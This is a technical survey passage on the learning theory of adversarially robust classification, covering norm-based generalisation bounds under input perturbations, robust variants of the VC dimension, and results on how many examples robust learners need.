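Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, expand the network into a tree with a separate branch for every path from the first layer to the output. In the tree, the adversary may choose a different perturbation for each path. A real adversary must use the same perturbation for all of them, so the tree's loss is never below the true worst-case loss. In the two-unit example, the tree adversary moves the input to 1 on one path and to −1 on the other, which gives a margin of −1.9, while the true worst-case margin is −1.

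Each path now has an explicit worst perturbation, as in the linear case, so ordinary methods apply. The attack adds a complexity term proportional to r/√n, to the square root of the depth and to the largest dual norm among the rows of A₁. For ℓ∞ attacks, limiting the ℓ1 norms of these rows therefore avoids an explicit √d here too. Khim and Loh concluded that perturbations have a somewhat limited effect on generalisation. The bound's weakness is that its training term now uses the tree's losses. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, object that the tree's overestimate grows exponentially with depth and can make the bound vacuous.

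Yin and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, earlier work had replaced the adversary's maximisation, which is hard to compute, with a semidefinite program. This is an optimisation over matrices that can be solved in polynomial time, and its value is never below the true maximum. The attack adds 2rab₂/(γ√n) to Yin and colleagues' bound, where a is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A₁. This term has no explicit √d either.

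Both results are valid upper bounds on robust error, but they don't bound the robust gap. Write R̂_sur for the average surrogate loss on the training sample. The theorems have the form

R(f) ≤ R̂_sur(f) + (complexity of the surrogate losses).

Subtracting R̂(f) from both sides leaves R̂_sur(f) − R̂(f) on the right, and no theorem guarantees that this difference is small. Adversarial training doesn't directly minimise the difference, since it minimises an approximation of R̂.

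Qingyi Gao and Xiao Wang (2021) used the loss after a one-step attack, which shifts each coordinate by r in the direction given by the gradient. This surrogate can underestimate the robust loss because one step may miss the worst perturbation, so the robust error can be high even when the surrogate loss is low. According to Xiao, Fan and colleagues, Gao and Wang's bound requires the gradient to have size at least κ at every input, and the bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero.

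### Covering the weights or the perturbations

Bounding the true robust gap requires comparing two networks whose worst inputs differ. Awasthi and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer in 2020, but their bound has an extra factor of about √(dm) under general assumptions. In 2022, Xiao, Fan and colleagues first circulated a short argument for deeper networks.

Take two networks f and g and an example with label +1. Let f have the higher worst-case margin of the two, and let z be the worst input for g. The worst-case margin of f is at most f(z), because z is one of the inputs that the adversary could have used against f. Therefore

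min f − min g ≤ f(z) − g(z),

where both minima run over U(x). The worst-case margins differ by no more than the two networks differ at one single input. In the two-unit example, the worst input jumps from 1 to −1 when the output weights change, but the worst-case margin stays at −1.

Nothing is known about z in advance except that it lies in U(x), so the two networks have to be close on all of U(x). Xiao, Fan and colleagues ensure this by covering the weights themselves. If every matrix of g is close to the corresponding matrix of f, then f and g are close at every input of limited length. For matrices with Frobenius norms of at most M₁, …, M_K and inputs of length at most B, they obtain for ℓ2 attacks

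Rad ≤ O( (B + r) m √(K log K) · M₁⋯M_K / √n ).

The factor m comes from covering all matrices of a given Frobenius norm. This takes a number of points exponential in the number of weights, and the square root of the number of weights then appears in the bound. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it contributes a factor of 1,000. A comparable natural bound, which Xiao, Fan and colleagues cite from Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, has no such factor.

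Mustafa and colleagues instead cover the perturbations. They replace U(x) with a fine grid and add every grid point around every training input to the sample. This removes the maximum over U(x), so natural covering bounds apply to the enlarged sample. With ten values per pixel and 784 pixels, the grid has 10⁷⁸⁴ points around each image, but this number enters the bound only through the square root of its logarithm, which is about 42. In general this factor grows like √d. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) give an extra factor of √(Kd) or more for deep networks.

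The grid has an advantage for attacks with few parameters. Four numbers describe a rotation or shear of an image, so a grid over such attacks has only four dimensions, however many pixels the image has. The method also covers attacks other than adding a small vector to the input.

### A cover that works for every input

Xiao, Sun and colleagues removed the extra factors with what they call a uniform cover. This is a finite set of matrices that covers a layer's possible outputs for every list of perturbed inputs the adversary could choose.

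Their theorem allows any perturbation sets and any activation functions σᵢ with σᵢ(0) = 0 whose slope is at most ρᵢ. The loss takes values between 0 and 1 and changes by at most λ times the change in the network's output. Each matrix Aᵢ has spectral norm at most sᵢ, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most aᵢ. Let B̃ be the greatest Euclidean length of any input that the adversary can substitute for a training input. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

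(expected worst-case loss) − (average worst-case training loss) ≤ Õ( (B̃λ/√n) · ∏ρᵢsᵢ · ( Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

For classification, setting λ = 1/γ gives a bound on robust error. The training term is then the fraction of training examples that the adversary can push to a margin of γ or less.

The published proof has a gap. A uniform cover guarantees a good replacement Ã for A only once the inputs are fixed, and different inputs may need a different Ã. The proof applies this guarantee to the input z from the comparison of two networks, but z can depend on the replacement network, so the choice is circular. Maurey's argument closes the gap because its average Ã is within a/√k of A in Frobenius norm and is chosen without using the inputs. The same Ã therefore works for every input of limited length, and the cover needs no more matrices than before.

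The uniform cover can also be seen as a cover of the weights. It is smaller than the one in the 2026 paper because it covers only matrices with a limited sum of absolute entries, a much smaller set. Its size can still depend on the width through this sum. If all entries of an m × m matrix have the same absolute value, the sum is m times the Frobenius norm.

If we replace B̃ with B, the greatest length of the clean inputs, the theorem becomes the natural bound from the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper. Their published bound is tighter because it uses the row lengths bᵢ instead of aᵢ, and aᵢ can be up to √d times as large as bᵢ. Its proof rescales the matrices according to the data, which is harder when an adversary can change the data. Xiao, Sun and colleagues regard the difference as minor. Bartlett and colleagues did find that the choice of norm made a negligible difference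 to their plots of normalised margins, but those plots were for naturally trained networks.

### The length of the perturbed inputs

The remaining difference between the robust and natural bounds is that the robust bound has B̃ in place of B. An ℓ2 attack of radius r can increase an input's ℓ2 norm by at most r, so B̃ ≤ B + r. An ℓ∞ attack of the same radius can increase it by up to r√d, so B̃ ≤ B + r√d.

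The theorem is therefore consistent with the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, whose term L + r√d has the same form as the factor B + r√d. The claim that robust and natural complexity nearly match holds only because B̃ contains the √d. On real images, the r√d term can have a small effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a common attack radius is 8/255. If these numbers have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has length 27.7, and the attack adds at most 1.7 to that length, or 6%.

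The √d factor is not always necessary. For a single layer, the bound is proportional to a(B + r√d)/√n, where a limits the ℓ1 norm of the weights, but the linear theorem gives an extra term of only ra/(2√n) for such weights. The lower bound is consistent with this because its linear classifiers have a limited ℓ2 norm and may have a much larger ℓ1 norm.

If the adversary may leave the input unchanged, B̃ is at least B, so the robust bound cannot be smaller than the natural one. The two bounds are equal when no attack increases the largest input norm, for instance when the adversary may only mirror an image.

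The true complexities may behave differently from these bounds. In the linear case, the sign-flipping proof showed that an attack never reduces the complexity of the margins. For a network, the same proof yields the average of the highest and lowest margins over U(x), which equals the margin at x if the network is linear but may differ from it otherwise. For example, networks that oscillate between −1 and 1 within every U(x) all have a worst-case margin of −1 on every example, so their robust complexity is zero, although their natural margins may follow the random signs closely. The norm-based bound does not reflect this effect and grows with r. However, these networks all have a robust error of 1.

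PAC-Bayesian bounds also use norms. They bound the average error of a network with randomly perturbed weights, then relate it to the original network's error. Bartlett and colleagues showed that, apart from logarithms, the PAC-Bayesian bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro for natural error never improves on theirs. It replaces bᵢ with √m times the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large, and combines the layers less efficiently. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) and Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) extended the PAC-Bayesian approach to robust error. The ranking of the two methods may not hold there, because the uniform cover uses aᵢ, which can exceed √m times the Frobenius norm for dense matrices.

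### Weight norms in trained networks

Even when the formulas for two bounds are the same, their values can differ, because adversarial training produces different weights. Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured this on 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained some networks normally and others against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. For each network, they divided the product of the Frobenius norms of all layers by the margin at the 5th percentile of the training examples. This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training, mostly because the product of norms was larger, but also because the margins were somewhat smaller.

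The errors of the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Training method | Error measured | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | natural | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Standard | robust | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | natural | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

Xiao, Fan and colleagues explain the increase from 10 to 26 points by the larger weights, and the increase from 26 to 59 points by the factors that the attack adds to the bound. The first explanation is plausible, although adversarial training changes more about a network than its norms. The second depends on the bound. Their own bound has an extra factor of m under attack, but the 2024 theorem shows that this factor comes from the proof method. Without it, the longer inputs account for an increase of about 6%, while the gap more than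 doubled. The smaller margins of perturbed examples may account for some of the rest.

The second row of the table does not fit the pattern. The normally trained network has a larger robust bound than natural bound, but its robust gap is zero because the attack succeeds on every image.

The bounds are also vacuous in practice, exceeding 10⁹ for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that natural norm-based bounds have the same problem.

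A more direct test is to penalise large weights during training. Yin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with an ℓ1 penalty and found that the robust gap shrank as the penalty increased. Xiao, Fan and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, while training a 16-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Increasing the penalty at first reduced both the norms and the robust gap, but the training error rose. The smallest product of norms they reached was 6.0 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, which is still about three times the 1.9 × 10¹² of standard training. At weight decays of 0.006 and above, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, and at 0.009 the training and test errors were both 90%, the same as random guessing among ten categories.

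## Three versions of the VC dimension for robust learning

Norm-based bounds depend on margins, and the margins of a class can vary widely even when its robust errors hardly vary. The VC dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on which examples a classifier gets wrong. Without an adversary, the VC dimension v controls both how fast training errors approach true errors over the whole class and how many examples the best learner needs. Under attack, these two quantities can differ greatly, and the number of labels a learner needs can differ from both. Researchers have therefore defined several versions of the VC dimension for robust learning.

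### Patterns of robust mistakes

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, build the adversary into the classifier. They replace each classifier h by a corrupted version h̃ with three possible outputs:

- h̃(x) = +1 if h gives +1 to every point of U(x),
- h̃(x) = −1 if h gives −1 to every point of U(x),
- h̃(x) = ⊥ if h uses both labels on U(x).

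The value ⊥ always counts as wrong, because the adversary can then pick a point that h mislabels. So h makes a robust mistake on the example (x, y) exactly when h̃(x) ≠ y.

The adversarial VC dimension (AVC) is the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers produce every possible pattern of mistakes. The ordinary definition can ignore the labels, because changing an example's label only swaps right and wrong. Labels matter under attack because a classifier that outputs ⊥ is wrong whichever label the example has. When the adversary could replace any input with any other, the robust losses had VC dimension 1, so AVC = 1.

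AVC governs uniform convergence, the property that the largest robust gap over the class shrinks as n grows. Cullina and colleagues proved that RERM comes within ε of the lowest robust error in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, once n reaches a constant times

(AVC · log(AVC/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

A finer argument removes the factor log(AVC/ε), which leaves the natural formula with AVC in place of v. Uniform convergence also requires a finite AVC. If the AVC is infinite, then for any n there are 2n labelled examples on which the classifiers produce every pattern of robust mistakes. If the data are drawn uniformly from these examples, a training sample of size n misses at least half of them. Some classifier is then robustly correct on the whole training sample and wrong on all the other examples, so its robust gap is at least 50 percentage points.

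The output ⊥ makes sense only because robust error compares the labels on U(x) with the label of x itself. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) uses a different definition, in which a classifier errs if it disagrees with the true label of the perturbed input. Under that definition, no non-trivial class is learnable on every distribution, even if the adversary can change only one input bit, and the dimensions in this section do not apply.

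### Linear classifiers keep their dimension

Linear classifiers with an offset predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − c and have v = d + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that the AVC of these classifiers is also d + 1 under every ℓs attack of bounded radius. This result answered a question Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had raised at about the same time.

To prove the upper bound, we rescale the weights so that their dual norm is 1. Then y(⟨w, x⟩ − c) is the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, and the classifier makes a robust mistake exactly when this distance is at most r. For n given examples, the list of n signed distances depends linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and c, so all such lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If n > d + 1, some non-zero list q is orthogonal to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero.

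No classifier can be robustly correct on exactly the examples with qᵢ > 0. If one were, subtracting r from each of its signed distances would leave positive numbers where qᵢ > 0 and numbers of at most zero elsewhere, so multiplying each by qᵢ and adding them up would give a positive total. But q is orthogonal to the list of distances, so the total is −r(q₁ + … + qₙ), which is at most zero. One pattern of mistakes is therefore always missing. A second proof covers every classifier whose +1 and −1 regions are both convex, including the constant classifiers.

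The lower bound is easier to prove. Linear classifiers can label d + 1 suitable points in every way, and if we spread these points far enough apart, a perturbation of size r does not change the labels.

The attack lowers the AVC only if the adversary can move inputs without limit in some direction. If these directions form a subspace of dimension m, then AVC = d + 1 − m. Suppose an adversary can set 84 known pixels of a 784-pixel image to any value and change the others slightly. A linear classifier that gives any of the 84 pixels a non-zero weight makes a robust mistake on every example. The remaining classifiers use only 700 pixels, so the AVC is 701 instead of 785. Deleting the 84 pixels before natural training would give the same reduction.

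### A class of VC dimension 1 with a large AVC

An attack can raise the dimension of other classes. Cullina and colleagues take the grid of points in d dimensions with whole-number coordinates. For each grid point p, their class contains the classifier that gives +1 to p and −1 to every other point. The class has VC dimension 1 because no classifier in it gives +1 to two points.

The adversary may now change each coordinate by at most 1. Consider d examples, all with the label −1, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and +1 in the other coordinates. Use the 2^d classifiers whose special point p has only 0s and 1s as coordinates. If pᵢ = 0, then p differs from example i by at most 1 in every coordinate, so the adversary can move the example to p and cause a mistake. If pᵢ = 1, the two differ by 2 in coordinate i, so the adversary cannot reach p. Each classifier therefore errs on exactly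 the examples with pᵢ = 0. Together the classifiers produce all 2^d patterns of errors, so the AVC is at least d.

In two dimensions the examples are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Under the attack, the classifier for p = (0, 0) errs on both, the one for (0, 1) on only the first, the one for (1, 0) on only the second, and the one for (1, 1) on neither. Without an attack, a classifier errs on examples labelled −1 only at p itself, so no two classifiers err on the same one. With the attack, it errs on such examples at all 3^d grid points in a cube around p, and the cubes for different p can overlap in many ways.

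This can greatly harm generalisation. Suppose d = 1,000 and the data are drawn uniformly from the 1,000 examples. All 2^1000 classifiers have natural error 0, so their natural gap is also 0. After 500 training examples, RERM may choose a classifier that is robustly correct on the sample but makes a robust mistake on every unseen example, which gives a robust gap of at least 50 percentage points.

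Yet this robust problem is trivial for an improper learner. No classifier in the class gives +1 to a whole perturbation set, so each one makes a robust mistake on every example labelled +1. The constant classifier that always answers −1 makes mistakes only on those examples. It therefore does at least as well as any member of the class on every distribution, and a learner can output it without seeing any data. The large AVC here reflects a weakness of RERM and of uniform convergence.

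The number of points in U(x) limits how far an attack can raise the AVC. If every perturbation set has at most q points, the perturbation sets of n examples contain at most nq points, which a class of VC dimension v can label in at most (enq/v)^v ways. Each labelling determines one pattern of robust mistakes, so all 2ⁿ patterns can occur only if n is at most of order v log q. Montasser credits a matching sample-complexity bound for RERM to Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour. In the grid example, v = 1 and q = 3^d, so log q is proportional to d and the limit is tight up to a constant.

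Infinite perturbation sets remove this limit. Montasser and colleagues choose m inputs with disjoint balls around them and define one classifier for each subset of the inputs. For each input in its subset, the classifier labels one point in that input's ball −1, and it labels everything else +1. No two classifiers label the same point −1, so the VC dimension is at most 1. But if all m inputs have the label +1, each classifier makes robust mistakes on exactly the inputs in its subset. Every pattern of robust mistakes on the m inputs therefore occurs, and m can be as large as we like.

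### Shattering whole perturbation sets

AVC treats ⊥ as a mistake, so ⊥ can contribute to shattering. The VC_U dimension is a stricter definition that does not allow this. It is the largest number k of inputs x₁, …, x_k such that, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some classifier in the class gives the label yᵢ to all of U(xᵢ) for every i. For linear classifiers and ℓ2 balls, Montasser and colleagues identify the VC_U dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, an older measure of how many points a class can label in every way with a given margin.

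*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) shows that the number of labelled examples needed in the robustly realisable setting scales with VC_U. In the simplest case, the learner already knows which inputs can occur. It can then discard every classifier that uses both labels on the perturbation set of some possible input, because such a classifier can't have zero robust error. The VC dimension of the remaining classifiers on the possible inputs is at most VC_U. In the worst case, the learner then needs on the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples.

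A learner who does not know where the inputs lie may need far more examples. Montasser and colleagues construct a class for which VC_U is 0 and robust learning is still impossible. Take infinitely many pairs of inputs (aᵢ, bᵢ). The closed balls of radius r around aᵢ and bᵢ touch at a single point uᵢ, and balls from different pairs are disjoint. Every classifier in the class labels the ball around aᵢ +1 and the ball around bᵢ −1, except at uᵢ, which can have either label. The class contains every combination of labels for the points uᵢ. No classifier in it labels the whole ball around aᵢ −1 or the whole ball around bᵢ +1, so VC_U = 0. The printed versions in both papers mistakenly give every uᵢ the label +1, but the argument needs uᵢ to take both labels.

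In the robustly realisable setting, this learner knows the label of every unperturbed input before training, so its natural error is 0. To be robust, it must also label uᵢ as +1 if aᵢ occurs in the data and as −1 if bᵢ occurs. It therefore has to learn which of the two occurs for each pair, and with infinitely many pairs, no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions. The training labels don't help, because the inputs alone show which of the two occurs.

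Montasser and colleagues turned this difficulty into a further dimension, the robust shattering dimension RS_U. It is the largest number k for which we can find inputs x₁, …, x_k and, for each xᵢ, two inputs zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ with these properties:

- The adversary can reach xᵢ from both zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻, so xᵢ lies in U(zᵢ⁺) and in U(zᵢ⁻).
- For every choice of labels, some classifier gives +1 to all of U(zᵢ⁺) wherever yᵢ = +1 and −1 to all of U(zᵢ⁻) wherever yᵢ = −1.

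In the example of the touching balls, xᵢ is the shared point uᵢ, and RS_U is infinite.

RS_U gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed for supervised robust learning, in which the learner sees only labelled examples. For each i, the data contain either zᵢ⁺ with the label +1 or zᵢ⁻ with the label −1, chosen at random. A learner who has not seen the chosen example has to guess the label of xᵢ and is wrong half of the time. By spreading a small amount of probability over many such examples, Montasser and colleagues proved that every learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realisable setting, and the same with ε² in place of ε in the agnostic setting. They left open whether RS_U also gives an upper bound. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) later characterised robust learnability with a different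 dimension, based on a graph of classifiers.

### How the dimensions compare

If the adversary may leave inputs alone, then

VC_U ≤ RS_U ≤ VC.

The first inequality follows from choosing zᵢ⁺ = zᵢ⁻ = xᵢ. The second holds because the classifiers in the definition of RS_U label the points x₁, …, x_k themselves in every possible way. The gap in either inequality can be infinite.

AVC can be larger or smaller than VC, but it is never smaller than RS_U. The second claim follows from labelling each zᵢ⁺ as +1. A classifier that gives +1 to all of U(zᵢ⁺) is then robustly correct on zᵢ⁺. A classifier that gives −1 to all of U(zᵢ⁻) makes a robust mistake on zᵢ⁺, because it gives −1 to xᵢ, which the adversary can reach from zᵢ⁺. All 2^k patterns of mistakes therefore occur on these k examples.

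| Class and attack | VC | AVC | RS_U | VC_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers on an infinite space, adversary can replace any input by any other | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear classifiers with offset, bounded ℓs attack | d + 1 | d + 1 | d + 1 | d + 1 |
| Single points on the grid, ℓ∞ attack of radius 1 | 1 | at least d | 0 | 0 |
| Touching balls | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

### Attacks within blocks

An attack milder than replacing any input with any other can reduce the dimension without making the class useless. Suppose the input space consists of k blocks of b points each, the class contains all labellings of the kb points, and the adversary can move an input anywhere within its block. For example, a block could contain all rotated versions of one image.

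The VC dimension is kb, since the class contains every labelling. The AVC is k. Two examples from the same block with the same label are either both robustly correct or both wrong. If their labels differ, they can't both be robustly correct. Either way, some pattern of mistakes is impossible, so a set with every pattern has at most one example per block. Taking one example from each block gives k, because the class contains all labellings that are constant on blocks. The same labellings show that VC_U = k, so RS_U, which lies between VC_U and AVC, is also k.

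Uniform convergence is therefore faster for the robust loss than for the natural loss. Suppose 1,000 points are split into 10 blocks of 100, all points in a block share the same true label, and 200 training examples are drawn uniformly. The training sample misses about 82% of the points. Some classifier fits every training example and errs on every missed point, so the largest natural gap is about 82 percentage points. Robust mistakes affect whole blocks, so the largest robust gap depends only on how far the share of training examples in each block differs from 10%. This gap is typically about 8 percentage points.

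The learner benefits too. If ERM guesses at random on the points it has not seen, its natural error is about 41%. RERM has almost certainly seen every block and labels each one correctly, so its natural and robust errors are both 0. The useful information, that labels are constant on blocks, comes from the perturbation set. A learner who already knew this could use it without an adversary.

RERM's natural accuracy is limited when the blocks do not match the labels. Suppose that in every block 70 points have one label and 30 have the other. The best robust classifier gives each block its majority label, so its natural and robust errors are both 30%. RERM learns this classifier quickly but never improves on it. ERM starts with a higher natural error, but its error falls below RERM's after about 510 examples and eventually reaches 0. The small AVC helps natural accuracy only while there are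 too few examples to learn the points one by one.

### Linear classifiers on inputs of bounded length

For linear classifiers, VC_U can be small while the other dimensions stay large. Consider classifiers without an offset, which predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Inputs have d = 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 images do, and Euclidean length at most 1. The adversary can move an input by up to r = 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. The VC dimension of these classifiers is 3,072.

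Attias and colleagues give VC_U as 1/r² in this setting. To see that it is at most 100, suppose the class can give k whole perturbation sets every combination of labels. For each choice of labels there is a weight vector w of length 1 with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ r for every i. Adding up these k inequalities gives

kr ≤ ⟨w, y₁x₁ + … + y_k x_k⟩ ≤ ‖y₁x₁ + … + y_k x_k‖₂.

If we choose the labels at random, the average squared length of the sum on the right is ‖x₁‖₂² + … + ‖x_k‖₂², which is at most k. Some choice of labels therefore makes the length at most √k. For this choice kr ≤ √k, so k ≤ 1/r² = 100. Ninety-nine perpendicular inputs of length 1 nearly reach this limit, because w can give them all a margin of 1/√99, slightly more than 0.1. Without the bound on the inputs, we could spread the points out, and VC_U would be as large as the VC dimension.

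The AVC is still at least d − 1 = 3,071. Let u, e₁, …, e₃₀₇₁ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and take the inputs

xᵢ = 0.2u + 0.97eᵢ,

all with the label +1. Their length is about 0.99. For any list of signs s₁, …, s₃₀₇₁, let

w = 0.5u + √(0.75/3071) · (s₁e₁ + … + s₃₀₇₁e₃₀₇₁).

This vector has length 1, since 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The margin of example i is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.0156 × sᵢ, or about 0.1 + 0.015sᵢ, which is 0.115 if sᵢ = +1 and 0.085 if sᵢ = −1. The attack subtracts 0.1, so the classifier makes a robust mistake exactly where sᵢ = −1. All 2^3071 patterns of robust mistakes therefore occur, although every classifier has natural error 0 on the examples. The common component 0.2u puts all the margins close to the threshold, where a small change in w can change whether the attack succeeds. The AVC is therefore at least 3,071, and the earlier proof for linear classifiers, without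 the offset, shows that it is at most 3,072, so uniform convergence gives almost no better bound for the robust loss than for the natural loss.

A better learner cannot avoid this sample requirement, because RS_U is also at least 3,071. Let xᵢ = 0.9eᵢ, zᵢ⁺ = 0.9eᵢ + 0.1u and zᵢ⁻ = 0.9eᵢ − 0.1u. The adversary can reach xᵢ from both zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻. For any labels y₁, …, y₃₀₇₁, let w have length 1, with a component of 0.99 along u and the rest, about 0.141, spread evenly over the vectors yᵢeᵢ. Each zᵢ⁺ with yᵢ = +1 and each zᵢ⁻ with yᵢ = −1 then has a margin of about 0.099 + 0.0023 = 0.1013, enough to withstand the attack. By the lower bound of Montasser and colleagues, robust learning needs on the order of 3,071/ε examples in the worst case, even when a robust classifier exists.

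Both constructions rely on margins very close to 0.1. If a learner only has to withstand attacks of radius 0.05, and some classifier fits the data at radius 0.1, the learner can use a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows from 0.05 to 0.1. The resulting bound on the gap is of order 1/(0.05√n), with no factor of d.

At the full radius, the small VC_U helps only with natural error. If the data are robustly realisable, the number of labelled examples a suitable improper learner needs to reach low natural error depends on the 100 rather than the 3,072. This saving comes from assuming that a robust classifier exists, which rules out distributions that place inputs too close to every separating boundary, whereas in the block example uniform convergence itself was faster under attack.

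## How many examples the best robust learner needs

A class of VC dimension 1 can have an arbitrarily large AVC, and RERM may then need arbitrarily many examples. A better learner might still need only a few. In 2019, the best known bound on the number of examples such a learner needs was exponential in v for some classes. Since 2026, the best known bound has matched the one for natural learning up to a constant factor.

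### Why every proper learner can fail

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues showed that the difficulty is not specific to RERM. They used the earlier class of VC dimension 1 built from disjoint balls, in which no two classifiers label the same point −1. In an example with 300 inputs, all labelled +1, the class is restricted to classifiers that spoil exactly 100 of the balls. Each of these classifiers labels one point in each ball it spoils −1 and everything else +1. The data are drawn uniformly from 200 of the 300 inputs, so the classifier that spoils the other 100 balls has robust error 0.

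Suppose the learner sees 100 examples. A proper learner must output a classifier that spoils 100 balls. It can avoid the balls around inputs it has seen, but at least 200 other inputs remain, and at least half of these belong to the data. If the data's 200 inputs were chosen at random, the classifier therefore spoils at least 50 of their balls on average, so its average robust error is at least 25%. The same construction with m in place of 100 works against any proper learner that sees m examples. Montasser and colleagues combined the constructions for all m into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, on which no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

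An improper learner can achieve robust error 0 on the 300 inputs by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers. Each of the three may be vulnerable at many inputs, but no two label the same point −1, so the vote labels every point +1.

Such a gap need not occur in commonly used classes. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs under a bounded attack, the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, so robust empirical risk minimisation is good enough. Montasser and colleagues left open whether particular classes of neural networks have a gap.

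### The 2019 learner and the dual VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. In the realisable setting, their learner needs at most a constant times

(v·v* log(v·v*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The dual VC dimension v* reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. It is never more than 2^(v+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit. For v = 10 the limit is 2,047, so v·v* can be 20,470. For linear classifiers v* is about the same as v.

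The learner first runs RERM on every subset of about v training examples, which gives a long but finite list of classifiers. It then adds every perturbation of every training input to the sample, and merges two points whenever each classifier on the list gives both the same label. For any weighting of the remaining points, some classifier on the list is wrong on less than a third of the weight. Boosting, a standard method that repeatedly shifts weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, then finds a sequence of classifiers such that, at each point, at least 5/9 of them are right. Some selection of about v* of these classifiers still has a correct majority at every point.

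The guarantee comes from the fact that a few training examples determine the whole vote. Each of the v* voters is the output of RERM on about v examples, so k ≈ v·v* examples are enough to reconstruct the vote, and the other n − k serve as test data. If the vote makes no robust mistake on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust error is at most

(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

The factor v* is therefore the number of voters, and it was unclear whether robust learning needs that many examples or whether the factor comes only from this proof. The learner is also impractical because it calls RERM about n^v times, which is 10³⁰ calls for n = 1,000 and v = 10.

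### A graph of ambiguous data sets

In 2022, Montasser and colleagues described a nearly optimal learner for each class H and choice of perturbation sets U, using what they call the global one-inclusion graph. Each vertex is a collection of n labelled examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust mistake. An edge joins two collections if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining two, (x, y) and (x′, −y), have opposite labels and a common perturbation z.

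An edge represents a situation in which a learner trained on the n − 1 shared examples receives z and cannot tell whether the adversary started from x or from x′. Whichever label it chooses, it makes a robust mistake on one of them. Any learner therefore directs each edge towards the collection for which it labels z correctly.

If the directions can be chosen so that at most m examples in each collection have an edge pointing away from that collection, then some learner has an expected robust error of at most m/n after n − 1 examples. The best choice of directions gives a learner whose worst-case error with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

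Montasser and colleagues derived a dimension from this graph, written G here. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has no good choice of directions, meaning that every choice leaves some collection with a count of at least n/3. A class is robustly learnable exactly when G is finite. In the realisable setting, the number of examples needed is at least of order G/ε and at most of order

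(G log²(G/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This showed which classes are robustly learnable, but G is hard to compute because the graph can have infinitely many vertices. The 2019 theorem implies that G is at most of order v·v*, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that G is at most of order v, in which case the factor v* would come only from the 2019 proof.

### Exchanging the supremum and the average

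Montasser proved this conjecture in August 2026 with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same procedure on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. When the procedure is RERM and the data are robustly realisable, (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to a constant factor.

To see why voting helps, let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random training sample S. The expected robust error of a single RERM is

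E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_S [ sup over z in U(x) of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This quantity can stay large at any sample size, as the spoiled balls show. Montasser's proof exchanges the supremum and the average over S:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ sup over z in U(x) of P_S( h_S(z) ≠ y ) ].

In the first expression, the adversary chooses z after seeing h_S. In the second, the adversary chooses a single z to fool as large a share of the classifiers as possible. The best z depends on the data distribution but not on any particular training sample, so we can fix it in advance as a function z = φ(x).

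Once φ is fixed, the robust problem becomes a natural learning problem in which the inputs are the points φ(x) and the classifiers still come from a class of VC dimension at most v. RERM makes no robust mistakes on its training sample, so h_S labels every φ(xᵢ) correctly. Classical theorems about natural learning then bound the second expression by a constant times (v/n) log(n/v). A recent bound on the average of P_S² removes the logarithm.

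A majority vote makes a robust mistake on x only if at least half of the classifiers mislabel the same z in U(x). The exchanged expression controls how often this happens. Every classifier can be vulnerable somewhere in U(x), as long as they are vulnerable at different points. In the proofs for neural networks, the worst inputs depended on the weights. That dependence disappears here because the adversary has to attack the whole vote.

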